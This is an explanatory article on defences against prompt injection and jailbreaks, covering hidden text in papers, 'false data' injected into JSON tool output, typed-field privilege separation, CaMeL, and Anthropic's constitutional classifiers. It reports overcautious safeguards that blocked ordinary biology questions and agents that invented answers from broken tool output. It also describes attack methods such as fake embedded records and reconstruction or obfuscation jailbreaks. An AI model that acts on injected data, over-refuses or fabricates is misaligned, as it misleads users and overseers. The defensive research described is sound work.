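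Researchers have also hidden text in academic papers to influence peer reviews done by AI. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikkei Asia found such text in July 2025 in preprints from 14 institutions, and that Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 affected manuscripts. Some authors said the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI. Lin rejected this explanation because the instructions asked for praise, whereas a trap would more naturally tell the AI not to review the paper.

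Studies disagree about how well hidden instructions work. In tests by Federico Torrielli and colleagues, published in July 2026 and described by Search Engine Journal, hidden instructions to review a paper favourably succeeded more than 98% of the time with both ChatGPT and Gemini. But *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found negligible effects on most of the leading models in about 40,000 grading trials. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when the injection was long and came early or midway through a longer paper. The wording and the exact model evidently matter a great deal, so an application that may change models has good reason to remove hidden text even if its current model resists it.

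### Useful text that is hidden, and attacks that are not

Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside many words to stop two letters from connecting, and several Indian scripts use joiners to choose the form of a letter. Many emoji are sequences linked by a zero-width joiner, and removing it splits a family emoji into separate people. Zscaler's first stage deletes both characters. This does little damage in an English-language console, but in a Persian one it would corrupt ordinary writing. A more careful cleaner would keep joiners where the script or emoji needs them and delete them between Latin letters.

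Normalisation can also change meaning. Its stricter forms turn wide letters into ordinary ones, but they also flatten superscripts, so 10² becomes 102. They don't replace lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", because these are different letters.

Alternative text, which describes an image for people who cannot see it, is hidden from everyone else by design. Deleting it may remove a text-only model's only description of a chart, but keeping it, as Zscaler does, leaves a place for instructions that most people never see. Many scanned documents also have an invisible layer of machine-readable text over the page image to make them searchable. A rule against invisible text would delete all of this text, whereas a comparison with the image would find the same words on the page and keep them.

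Torrielli and colleagues also tested hidden text that a journal could plant in a paper to catch reviewers who use AI against its rules. A tool that strips hidden text before the model reads the paper would remove the journal's text along with any the authors had added, so the journal may lose this check on reviewers.

This cleaning does not affect visible instructions. Zscaler acknowledges in its documentation that a rule description containing a stock injection phrase passes through, and leaves that problem to the model. An applicant can also sway a model without hiding anything. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but aims to influence the model's rating. A recruiter could read all of it and see only a boastful candidate. The extra payment request in the emailed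 bill would also pass all four steps if the attacker typed it in the same black text as the rest.

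## Escaped JSON that passes its schema and is still misread

Many tools return structured records. When an agent fetches new mail, for example, the mail service typically returns JSON, a text format that puts the sender, subject and body in separate named fields. Ordinary code can check the record's form exactly, but the body still contains whatever the sender typed, and the model reads the whole record as text.

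*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) lists six structural characters. Curly brackets enclose a record, square brackets enclose a list, a colon separates a field's name from its value, and a comma separates items. Text values stand between quotation marks and may contain any character, as long as the program that writes them escapes quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks. To escape a quotation mark, the program puts a backslash before it, much as a web application doubles an apostrophe for SQL. An email body can therefore contain the text of an entire second record, and a parser will still find one record with a long body.

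### What a validator checks

Schema validation compares a record with a schema, which is a set of rules about its fields. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a working draft of an internet standard, treat a schema as a grammar. It defines a set of acceptable records, and a validator tests whether a given record belongs to the set. For an email, a developer might write these rules:

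| Rule | Keyword in JSON Schema | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, subject and body must be present | required | One with no sender |
| All three must be text | type | One whose subject is a number |
| The subject has at most 200 characters | maxLength | One with a subject of 5,000 characters |
| The sender must look like an email address | pattern | One whose sender has no @ sign |
| No other fields may appear | additionalProperties, set to false | One with an extra "priority" field |

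Schema validation is useful to ordinary code. Once the JSON passes, the program can read the sender without first checking that the field exists, and can store the subject in a database column that holds 200 characters.

Some schema rules check less than they appear to. A pattern can match anywhere in the text unless the developer anchors it to the start and end, so an unanchored pattern for email addresses accepts a whole paragraph with an address in it. The standard also has a "format" keyword with values such as "email", but JSON Schema (2020), the published version, treats it mainly as a label. The 2026 draft requires validators to leave the format check off by default. Even when a developer turns it on, it covers only syntax, and a validator need not check whether the address exists.

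An email body has to accept prose, whereas a field with a narrow type, such as a date, leaves little room for an attack. The developer can require text and limit its length, but any pattern strict enough to keep out a malicious request would also keep out ordinary emails. The bill from the earlier example therefore passes the schema with or without the added request for payment.

### Form and influence

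Schema validation checks whether data has the right form, while context-aware sanitisation deals with whether a given text should influence a given task. Under the draft standard, a validator must accept or reject a record using only the schema and the record itself, so it cannot consider the user's request, the conversation or payment history. It must also give the same verdict on two records that differ only in how a program escaped them. Dusseault and colleagues accept that an application may check records against outside data, but they leave such checks out of the standard.

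Because of these restrictions, a validator always returns the same result for the same record, and no wording in the body can change it. A context-aware sanitiser can't guarantee that consistency, but it can catch problems a validator cannot, such as a well-formed request that conflicts with the user's task.

Studies of schemas for a model's own output show that valid output can still be wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), several small models had to follow a schema when writing tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid JSON every time, and the schema did not change how often their calls were correct. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised valid output from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that take orders. The strongest model got 81.3% of cases right with a schema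 and 83.0% without one, a difference well within chance. The schema did reduce the share of unsafe results from Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 8.3%, but the paper still advises against letting valid output trigger a transaction directly.

Applications can combine sanitisation and validation. The Model Context Protocol (2025), the standard that Zscaler's server follows, requires servers to sanitise what their tools return and recommends that the applications calling them validate results before passing them to a model. Deleting words from raw JSON during sanitisation can leave a record that no parser accepts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) avoids this by parsing the record first, cleaning each field name and value separately, and then rebuilding it.

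Even after checking a record carefully, an application usually turns it back into text for the model. The Model Context Protocol recommends that tools return a plain-text copy of any structured result, so that older applications can use it. Once the record is text, the brackets and quotation marks that a parser relied on are tokens like any others.

### False data

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study what can go wrong at this point. They divide a tool's output into trusted data, which the tool itself generates, and untrusted data, which an outsider can write. In an email record, the field names and the sender's address are trusted, while the subject and body are untrusted. Even a fraudster's address is trusted data, because the mail service fills it in and the fraudster cannot change it.

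Suppose the body of an email contains text laid out like a second email, apparently from a colleague. A parser finds one email from the attacker. A model may find two, and attribute the second to the colleague. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection; "false data" is a plainer name. Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. An injected instruction succeeds when the model behaves as if *A* were part of the instructions:

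LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

False data succeeds when the model behaves as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

In the second case, the agent still does what the user asked, but with the wrong facts. If the bill arrived as a record, an attacker would not need to request an extra payment. Text in a description field might lead the model to mistake the attacker's account number for the one in the payment field, and the agent would then pay the right amount to the attacker.

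Choi and colleagues classify false data as indirect prompt injection. That stretches the usual definition, since the model follows only the user's instructions. False data also differs from the invented skills that some applicants hide in their CVs. A model correctly reads those as the applicant's claims, whereas false data misleads the model about who wrote something or which field it came from.

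### Simple questions about 157 records

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases in seven categories to measure how often models make this mistake. Six categories, with 112 cases in total, used JSON: calendar events, cloud files, emails, GitHub issues, GitHub comments and paper reviews. The other 45 cases used a list of the buttons and text on a web page, in the format a browser agent gives its model. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed, while the reviews and web pages were synthetic.

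Choi and colleagues tested six models released in 2025, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each case asked the model to look up a simple fact, such as who wrote the first comment, when an event starts, or how many files a folder contains. In the attacked versions, an untrusted field contained text resembling part of a record. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data instead of the real value.

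Between 31.3% and 43.3% of the attacks on JSON succeeded, depending on the model, even though the quotation marks in the inserted text were correctly escaped. On web pages the range was 33.3% to 100%. Browser agents do not escape page text, so those attacks could use the real markers. The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 67 attacks on JSON and 15 on web pages, which is still enough to show that the problem is common. Newer models may do better, but the strongest models in the test were not reliably safer than the smaller ones. For example, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer slightly more often than GPT-5-mini.

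### Why escaping does not help

After an opening quotation mark, a parser reads one character at a time and treats everything as plain text until it reaches an unescaped quotation mark. A language model instead relies on what it has learned from examples about how records look, so it can mistake a passage that closely resembles a record for a real one, even when the passage's quotation marks are escaped with backslashes.

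Two further tests support this explanation. Choi and colleagues replaced the escaped quotation marks and brackets with other characters, some of which have no function in JSON. No parser would treat the result as structure, but 35.8% to 43.3% of these attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.2. They also compared inserted text that formed a complete record with text whose fields did not fit together, which succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases. Structure evidently affects how models process the text, but they recognise it by overall resemblance.

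Models also misread records when nobody is attacking. In the same benchmark, they answered only 81% to 85% of the ordinary JSON questions correctly. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), which inspired the benchmark's design, found that every model it tested did better when the researchers cut a record down to the parts needed for the answer. The measured improvement is an upper limit on the gain from trimming, because they used the correct answer to decide what to keep.

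One way to avoid this misreading is to have the model write code that parses the JSON. *Less Is More* (2026) cites research in which models did 3% to 50% better when they wrote code to extract an answer from JSON than when they read it directly. When code looks up the author of the first comment, the parser keeps the comment's text separate from the author field. But a model still has to read the comments to summarise them.

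An application also cannot count on an agent to notice that something is wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined tools that returned incomplete or garbled results through ordinary faults. Agents often accepted plausible fragments at first sight and based an invented answer on them. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once invented an answer in 20.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it at least three times.

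### Stripping characters or randomising names

Choi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first deletes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. The filter has to delete a wide range of characters because so many can be misread as structure. Someone must also label which fields of each tool are untrusted.

The second remedy adds a random six-character suffix to every field name, changing "name" to "name_f7x9k2", for example. The application picks a new suffix when it runs, and an added prompt tells the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. If the suffix uses lower-case letters and digits, as in this example, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so an attacker who writes an email in advance has almost no chance of guessing it.

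Each cell below gives the accuracy on ordinary JSON questions, followed by the attack success rate. The attacker did not try to guess the suffixes.

| Model | No remedy | Characters stripped | Random suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% / 41.8% | 67.9% / 3.0% | 83.9% / 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% / 40.3% | 70.5% / 0.0% | 83.9% / 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% / 34.3% | 71.4% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 0.0% |
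| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% / 37.3% | 70.5% / 1.5% | 78.6% / 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% / 31.3% | 69.6% / 1.5% | 83.9% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% / 43.3% | 72.3% / 3.0% | 83.9% / 0.0% |

Both remedies stop nearly all the attacks on JSON. Stripping lowers accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, because untrusted fields also contain web addresses, file paths and other text that needs its punctuation. Choi and colleagues therefore consider it impractical. Random suffixes barely lower accuracy for four of the models, but they lower it by 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

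The suffixes protected JSON even when Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct one, with the attack success rate staying between 0 and 3.0%. If the suffixes worked only because they were secret, those attacks should have succeeded. The additional prompt may have made the models more careful about field names in general, but they report no test of the prompt alone.

Secrecy clearly did matter on web pages, where the remedy replaces the consecutive numbers that identify buttons and links with random codes. No attack succeeded without the right code, but 60% to 100% succeeded when the attacker had it. Stripping was less effective on web pages than on JSON, and up to 26.7% of attacks on web pages still succeeded.

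Random suffixes only work where data has field names or identifiers to attach them to. When a tool returns formatted text, with each author's name in bold above a comment, the text has neither.

### False data in a working agent

Misreading who wrote a comment causes harm only when an agent acts on the mistake. Choi and colleagues therefore added 108 false-data attacks to AgentDojo and made its tools return JSON. They ran these attacks and 935 of AgentDojo's existing instruction injections against an agent using GPT-5.2.

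With no added defence, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the false-data attacks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the instruction injections were stock attacks of a kind that developers train models to resist, while Choi and colleagues designed the false data for this test and matched it to the tools' format. Chang and colleagues found with a newer model that instructions tailored to the user's task succeed more often than stock ones. Even so, a success rate of almost half shows that resistance to injected instructions does not carry over to false data.

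Most of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested were designed to stop injected instructions:

| Defence | How it works | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A detector labels incoming text as an attack or not | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads any untrusted data | 40.7% |
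| Random suffixes | The application adds a random code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | One model chooses the tool calls, and another with no tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The same, and the system tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit what each tool call may contain | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The system also tracks indirect influence, such as untrusted data deciding which step comes next | 0% |

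Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks, because they contained no instructions for it to find. AlignmentCheck uses the wrong context for these attacks. It compares each action with the user's request, and paying a bill matches a request to pay a bill, whichever account receives the money. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the attacks through and referred 14 to a person. It correctly identified the injected data as the cause in only one of those 14, so its explanations for the other 13 would have misled a reviewer who relied on them.

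Separating the two models, as CaMeL does, prevents untrusted text from choosing the tool calls. But the model that reads this text can still extract a wrong sender or account number, which the other model then uses. Tracking origins should catch this, since a rule can forbid a payment to an account number that came from untrusted text. In the normal mode it rarely did, because a bug reported by Choi and colleagues dropped the label recording a value's origin when the reading model extracted the value. The 23.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work once repaired.

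Random suffixes worked less well in the agent than in the benchmark. The attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example by inserting an invented transaction into an account history. When the agent calculated the total, it included the false item despite its wrong suffix. An application could avoid this particular mistake by calculating the total in code.

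Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but it reduced benign utility from 86.5% to 36.5%. Benign utility was 83.3% with random suffixes and 81.4% with Progent, though each let through more than a fifth of the attacks. Choi and colleagues expect strict tracking to reduce utility most when agents must interpret large, loosely structured inputs such as web pages. Someone also has to write the rules for what each kind of data may influence, which is harder for a real assistant with dozens of tools than for AgentDojo's simulated ones.

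## Reducing a tool's answer to typed fields

A schema does little to protect a field that holds prose, but an agent does not always need the prose. One model can read the content and report only a few numbers or choices from a fixed list, while a separate model acts on that report without seeing the attacker's text. This is the strongest use of schema validation against prompt injection, because no field that reaches the acting model can hold a sentence.

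### A price, a star rating and an email

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest kettle with at least four stars. The agent needs three facts from each product page:

| Field | Type | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Number | 0 to 1,000 |
| Star rating | Number | 1 to 5 |
| In stock | True or false | |

A seller or reviewer can write anything on a product page, including an instruction to order ten kettles. If the tool returns only typed fields such as price and rating, the instruction does not fit in any of them, so the shopping agent never reads it. The agent also loses the descriptions and reviews, but a user who asked only for a comparison of prices and ratings does not need them.

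To summarise emails, a developer could define fields for the date, the kind of message and any amount owed, but an email explaining why a project is late would be reduced to a date and the type "other". A text field long enough for a useful summary is also long enough for an instruction. If only the user will read the summary, software can display it without showing it to the model that takes actions. That does not help a user who says "do what my colleague asks in this email", because that model has to understand the colleague's request, and no developer can list every possible request in advance.

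### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turn typed fields into a general design for agents. "Privilege separation" is a term from operating systems, where a small trusted program handles sensitive functions on behalf of programs that have no direct access to them. For an agent, the design has four steps:

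1. The developer decides which facts the agent needs from the untrusted content and writes a schema for them.
2. A quarantined model reads the content. It can read anything, but it has no control over the agent's actions.
3. The quarantined model fills in the fields. Software holds its answer to the schema, using the structured-output feature that most model providers offer.
4. A privileged model, which has the tools, reads the fields and the user's request and chooses an action.

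Only four types may pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one:

| Type | What it can hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | A whole number | A line number in a file |
| Floating-point number | A number with a fractional part | A price |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether an item is in stock |
| Enum | One item from a list that the developer has vetted | "Friday 15:00" |

A schema can combine these types into records and short arrays. Arrays have to be short because an attacker could encode a sentence as numbers in a long one for the privileged model to decode. Developers should also give every number a range, because an integer with hundreds of digits could encode a sentence too. Free text can be passed only as an opaque variable. Software stores the text under a name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool but cannot read the text.

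*L3M* (2026) describes a similar quarantined reader and calculates a limit on the untrusted page's influence. If the reader must answer with one of three words, the page has at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) of influence per call, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without the design. In the last two columns, the figure for the undefended agent comes first.

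| Agent | Untrusted content | What the privileged model receives | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Customer reviews | Two scores per review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | Emails from the other person | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Bug reports | The kind of bug, the likely scope of the fix and places in the code | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

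The shopping agent was tested on 500 requests in a simulated store, which are hard to fulfil even without attacks. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews, but it still reads the rest of the product page directly, so the 0% result applies only to attacks in reviews. On a marketplace where anyone can sell, product descriptions are also untrusted, and they contain details such as materials and sizes that are harder to reduce to scores.

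The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Without the defence, it gave private details from the user's calendar to a malicious correspondent in 63 of 100 conversations. With the defence, the privileged model receives only time slots, and the meeting description goes into the calendar as a variable that the model cannot read. The description came from a stranger, so any agent that later reads the calendar will need its own protection.

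Bug fixing was much harder to fit into fields. The quarantined model picks the kind of bug from a list of about fifty and gives file numbers and line ranges. A planner that sees only these fields writes three plans for a fix. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, then picks the best plan and returns only its number. The agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports, and say the schema took considerable testing to get right.

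Typed fields are still far better than nothing. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a bug-fixing agent whose privileged model received no information from the quarantined side, and it fixed none of the bugs. When they allowed free-text hints of up to 100 characters, each checked by a detector, it fixed 62.5%, about as many as with no defence. But allowing hints also removed the security guarantee. Stock attacks all failed, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%).

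### Tool result parsing

Writing a schema for every task takes work. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the agent's own model write the schema during the task. They observe that tools usually return more than the agent needs. For example, an agent that wants a colleague's email address may also receive a phone number, a postal address and a comments field, and an attacker could have written text in any of them.

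When the agent decides to call a tool, the system prompts the model to list the data the tool should return, its format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the tool answers, the model extracts the listed items and writes "None" for any it cannot find. The agent continues with the extracted values and never receives the full answer.

Having a language model extract values from a tool's answer into a specified format resembles using a typed schema but offers no comparable guarantee. The model also judges whether the values fit the format, and it reads any injected text while doing both. The specification can ask for text as well as numbers and dates.

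For longer text, such as an email to summarise, Yu and colleagues also give the text to the model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does not, the text goes to the agent. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to delete the words that led to the call. Another approach is to rewrite the text for the user's task. Because the test checks the text's effect and not known phrases, it can flag a to-do list that the user wants done, and it may miss an instruction that takes effect only later, like the one in Chang and colleagues' invoice.

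Yu and colleagues compared their method with four others on AgentDojo, using three open models. Each cell below gives benign utility, then the attack success rate for the strongest of three stock attacks.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70b | Qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 26.5% | 49% / 22.2% | 84% / 29.8% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% / 4.1% | 34% / 5.3% | 37% / 6.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after tool output | 69% / 14.8% | 55% / 11.8% | 77% / 16.9% |
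| Delimiters around tool output | 70% / 23.3% | 51% / 13.2% | 80% / 25.1% |
| Selecting the necessary tools in advance | 65% / 5.7% | 44% / 5.6% | 72% / 7.9% |
| Parsing, then the tool-call test | 48% / 0.5% | 29% / 0.0% | 45% / 0.1% |
| The tool-call test, then parsing | 44% / 0.3% | 28% / 0.2% | 37% / 0.0% |

Both combinations stop almost every attack, but they also prevent the agent from completing between a fifth and more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. For Qwen3-32b, much of the loss comes from the tool-call test, which often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. Parsing alone, with the whole conversation available to the parser, gave that model a benign utility of 72% and an attack success rate of 1.2%. This is arguably the best result in the study. It matches the benign utility of selecting tools in advance, with about a seventh of the successful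 attacks. But giving Llama-3.1-70b the whole conversation reduced its benign utility from 38% to 26%.

With the tool-call test first, Qwen3-32b oddly completed more tasks under attack (49%) than without an attack (37%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing helps when there is something to remove and otherwise causes mistakes. A simpler explanation may be the mix of tasks. Office workspace tasks make up 40 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks but well over half of its attack cases, so the two percentages cover different workloads. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Yu and colleagues used only stock attacks, and an attacker who knew about the parser could write text for it to extract.

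### False values of the right type

Restricting an answer to a number keeps commands out of it but doesn't ensure that the number is correct. If text on a product page causes the quarantined model to report the price of a 99.90 kettle as 9.99, the answer is still a valid number and the agent buys the wrong kettle. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap with the example of a user who asks to pay a doctor. Injected text replaces the doctor's address with the attacker's, which also has the expected format.

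The harm a false value does depends on how the agent uses it. The quarantined model scores reviews one at a time and the shopping agent takes the median, so a single hostile reviewer can spoil one score but will barely move the result unless the product has only a few reviews. The bug-fixing agent lacks this protection because all its fields come from one report, whose author could direct the agent to the wrong lines of code and also influence the judge.

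A value can also be false when nobody is attacking. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested forms with questions that the source text could not answer. Even when "insufficient evidence" was a permitted answer, the models never chose it for the overall sentiment and made up an answer instead. A model might therefore fill in a star rating for a product page with no reviews, so it is safer to have ordinary code copy the rating from the shop's own data where possible.

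Two studies of Jev, a commercial model that can answer only by choosing from a list of options, show how far untrusted text can sway a typed answer. In both, the model that reads the text also chooses the action, so the list of options is the only protection. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) inserted commands unrelated to the user's task. Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of 510 cases, or 3.5% after the attacker had revised the text using Jev's reported probabilities. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) used false information, such as a wrong explanation of a code in a security alert. Jev chose a wrong action in 55 of 120 runs when the wrong explanation appeared alongside the correct one, and in none when neutral text replaced the wrong explanation. When an ordinary search had to find the false document first, it caused only 5 wrong choices in 60. All these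 wrong choices would have passed a schema check, though the study covers only 20 tasks.

To catch a false value, a system has to consider who supplied it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims that $1,074.99 is due. Both are valid amounts, but only the order record is authoritative. On this view, the false amount is a prompt injection even if the buyer gives no instruction, because the buyer is trying to determine something they have no right to decide. This definition is broader than the one Jacob and colleagues use, and it seems more useful for payments, where the user loses the same money with or without an injected instruction.

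Two relatives of typed fields, the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, keep track of where text and values came from. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model sees only the names of variables. Ordinary software stores the text and inserts it where the privileged model directs. Willison let the privileged model see answers directly if they came from a fixed set of categories, an early form of the typed field. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, the system that Choi and colleagues tested against false data, because the quarantined model can still pass on a false value. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and the software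 that runs the program tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The system can then ask the user before sending an email to an untrusted address, although people who must approve too many actions tend to approve them all. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can also fail between agents. When one CaMeL agent includes untrusted text in a request to another, the second agent treats the text as its user's instructions.

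Zhang and colleagues tested this tracking on 90 cases like the refund, using five models. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 1.3% of the time with CaMeL set to accept important values only from trusted fields. But CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agents. The drop was smaller on AgentDojo, where Hu and colleagues measured completion rates of 30.9% with CaMeL and 61.9% with no defence, though they had reduced the number of times CaMeL could retry.

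For the emailed bill, an enum can provide some of this protection more simply. The application could build the list of permitted payees from accounts the user has paid before. A fraudster's new account would not be on the list, and no wording in the email could add it. The fraudster could still inflate the amount, and the user would have to approve the first bill from any new company.

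## Judging a user's prompt by the whole conversation: constitutional classifiers

An instruction in fetched content is a sign of a possible attack, because an email or a web page has no authority over the agent. Users do have that authority, and most of what they type to an assistant is a command. Even "ignore what I said before" is usually just a change of mind. Imperative wording is therefore weak evidence of an attack in a user's prompt, so a classifier has to judge the purpose of the request.

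A prompt's purpose often depends on facts outside it. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers need help with many of the same tasks as criminals. In a July 2026 account of its safeguards, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Any user can claim to be authorised, whether or not it is true.

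A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection, but the main worry is what the model might help the user do.

### Five plain checks

Before judging purpose, an application can run some simpler checks.

| Check | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether the prompt fits a limit on cost and time | Whether a long prompt is an attack or a contract |
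| Encoding | Whether the text is valid, and whether part of it looks encoded | Why someone encoded it |
| Language | The main language of a reasonably long message | Whether the request is acceptable in that language |
| Permitted topic | Whether the request concerns, say, biology | Whether a student or a weapon-maker is asking |
| Redaction of personal data | Whether the text contains card numbers and other data with a fixed form | Whether the task needs the data |

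Length limits also stop many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with a very large number of examples. But an attacker can spread other requests over several short messages.

Encoding and language checks are useful when the next filter works well only on plain English. The application can decode base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and check the result. The operator can reject languages it has not tested the filter on, though this turns away everyone who writes in them. Neither check catches a private code made of ordinary words.

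Redaction protects people's privacy but is not a way to judge the request. Card numbers have a check digit, so a program can find most of them, but names have no fixed form and may also be words for places or flowers. In the bill example, the assistant cannot make the payment without the account number, unless the application substitutes a placeholder and restores the number when it calls the payment tool.

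Checking a prompt's topic comes closer to judging its purpose, but can still badly misjudge it. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the safeguards covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger them. People can also have good reasons to ask about alarming topics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A topic check works better as a first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI uses a fast topic check to choose which conversations need a second check that takes more compute.

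### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are designed to make finer distinctions between requests. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the harmful ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

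Sharma and colleagues turn these rules into examples using a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, some of which run over several messages. Finally, the researchers add harmless material collected from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole set.

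The classifier learns what not to block from the harmless categories, which Sharma and colleagues found essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. In summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Fable 5 to describe permitted uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the safeguards then intervened about 85% less often on biology.

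### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the prompt before the model answers. The other reads only the answer, while the model is writing it. After each token, this output classifier estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far and *y* = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training compares the estimate at every token with the label for the complete answer, so the classifier learns to recognise harmful answers early.

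To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An LLM graded each answer against points that an unguarded model typically included, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. About 183 people took an active part and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

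However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute than the prototype and had rules for chemical weapons only. It reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and adding 23.7% to the compute required. Those increases are small enough for practical use, but the study did not put this version through the same human test.

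The input classifier provided most of the protection in one comparison. On a random sample of the human attackers' prompts, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Many of the best attacks exploited the grader. Participants reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or elicited very long answers that scored points through length alone. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

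### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues continued testing the two-classifier design and found two weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as a long block of computer code, and asks the model to put them together. The input classifier receives the question only in pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output then looks like a cookery question to the output classifier, which does not receive the prompt that set up the disguise.

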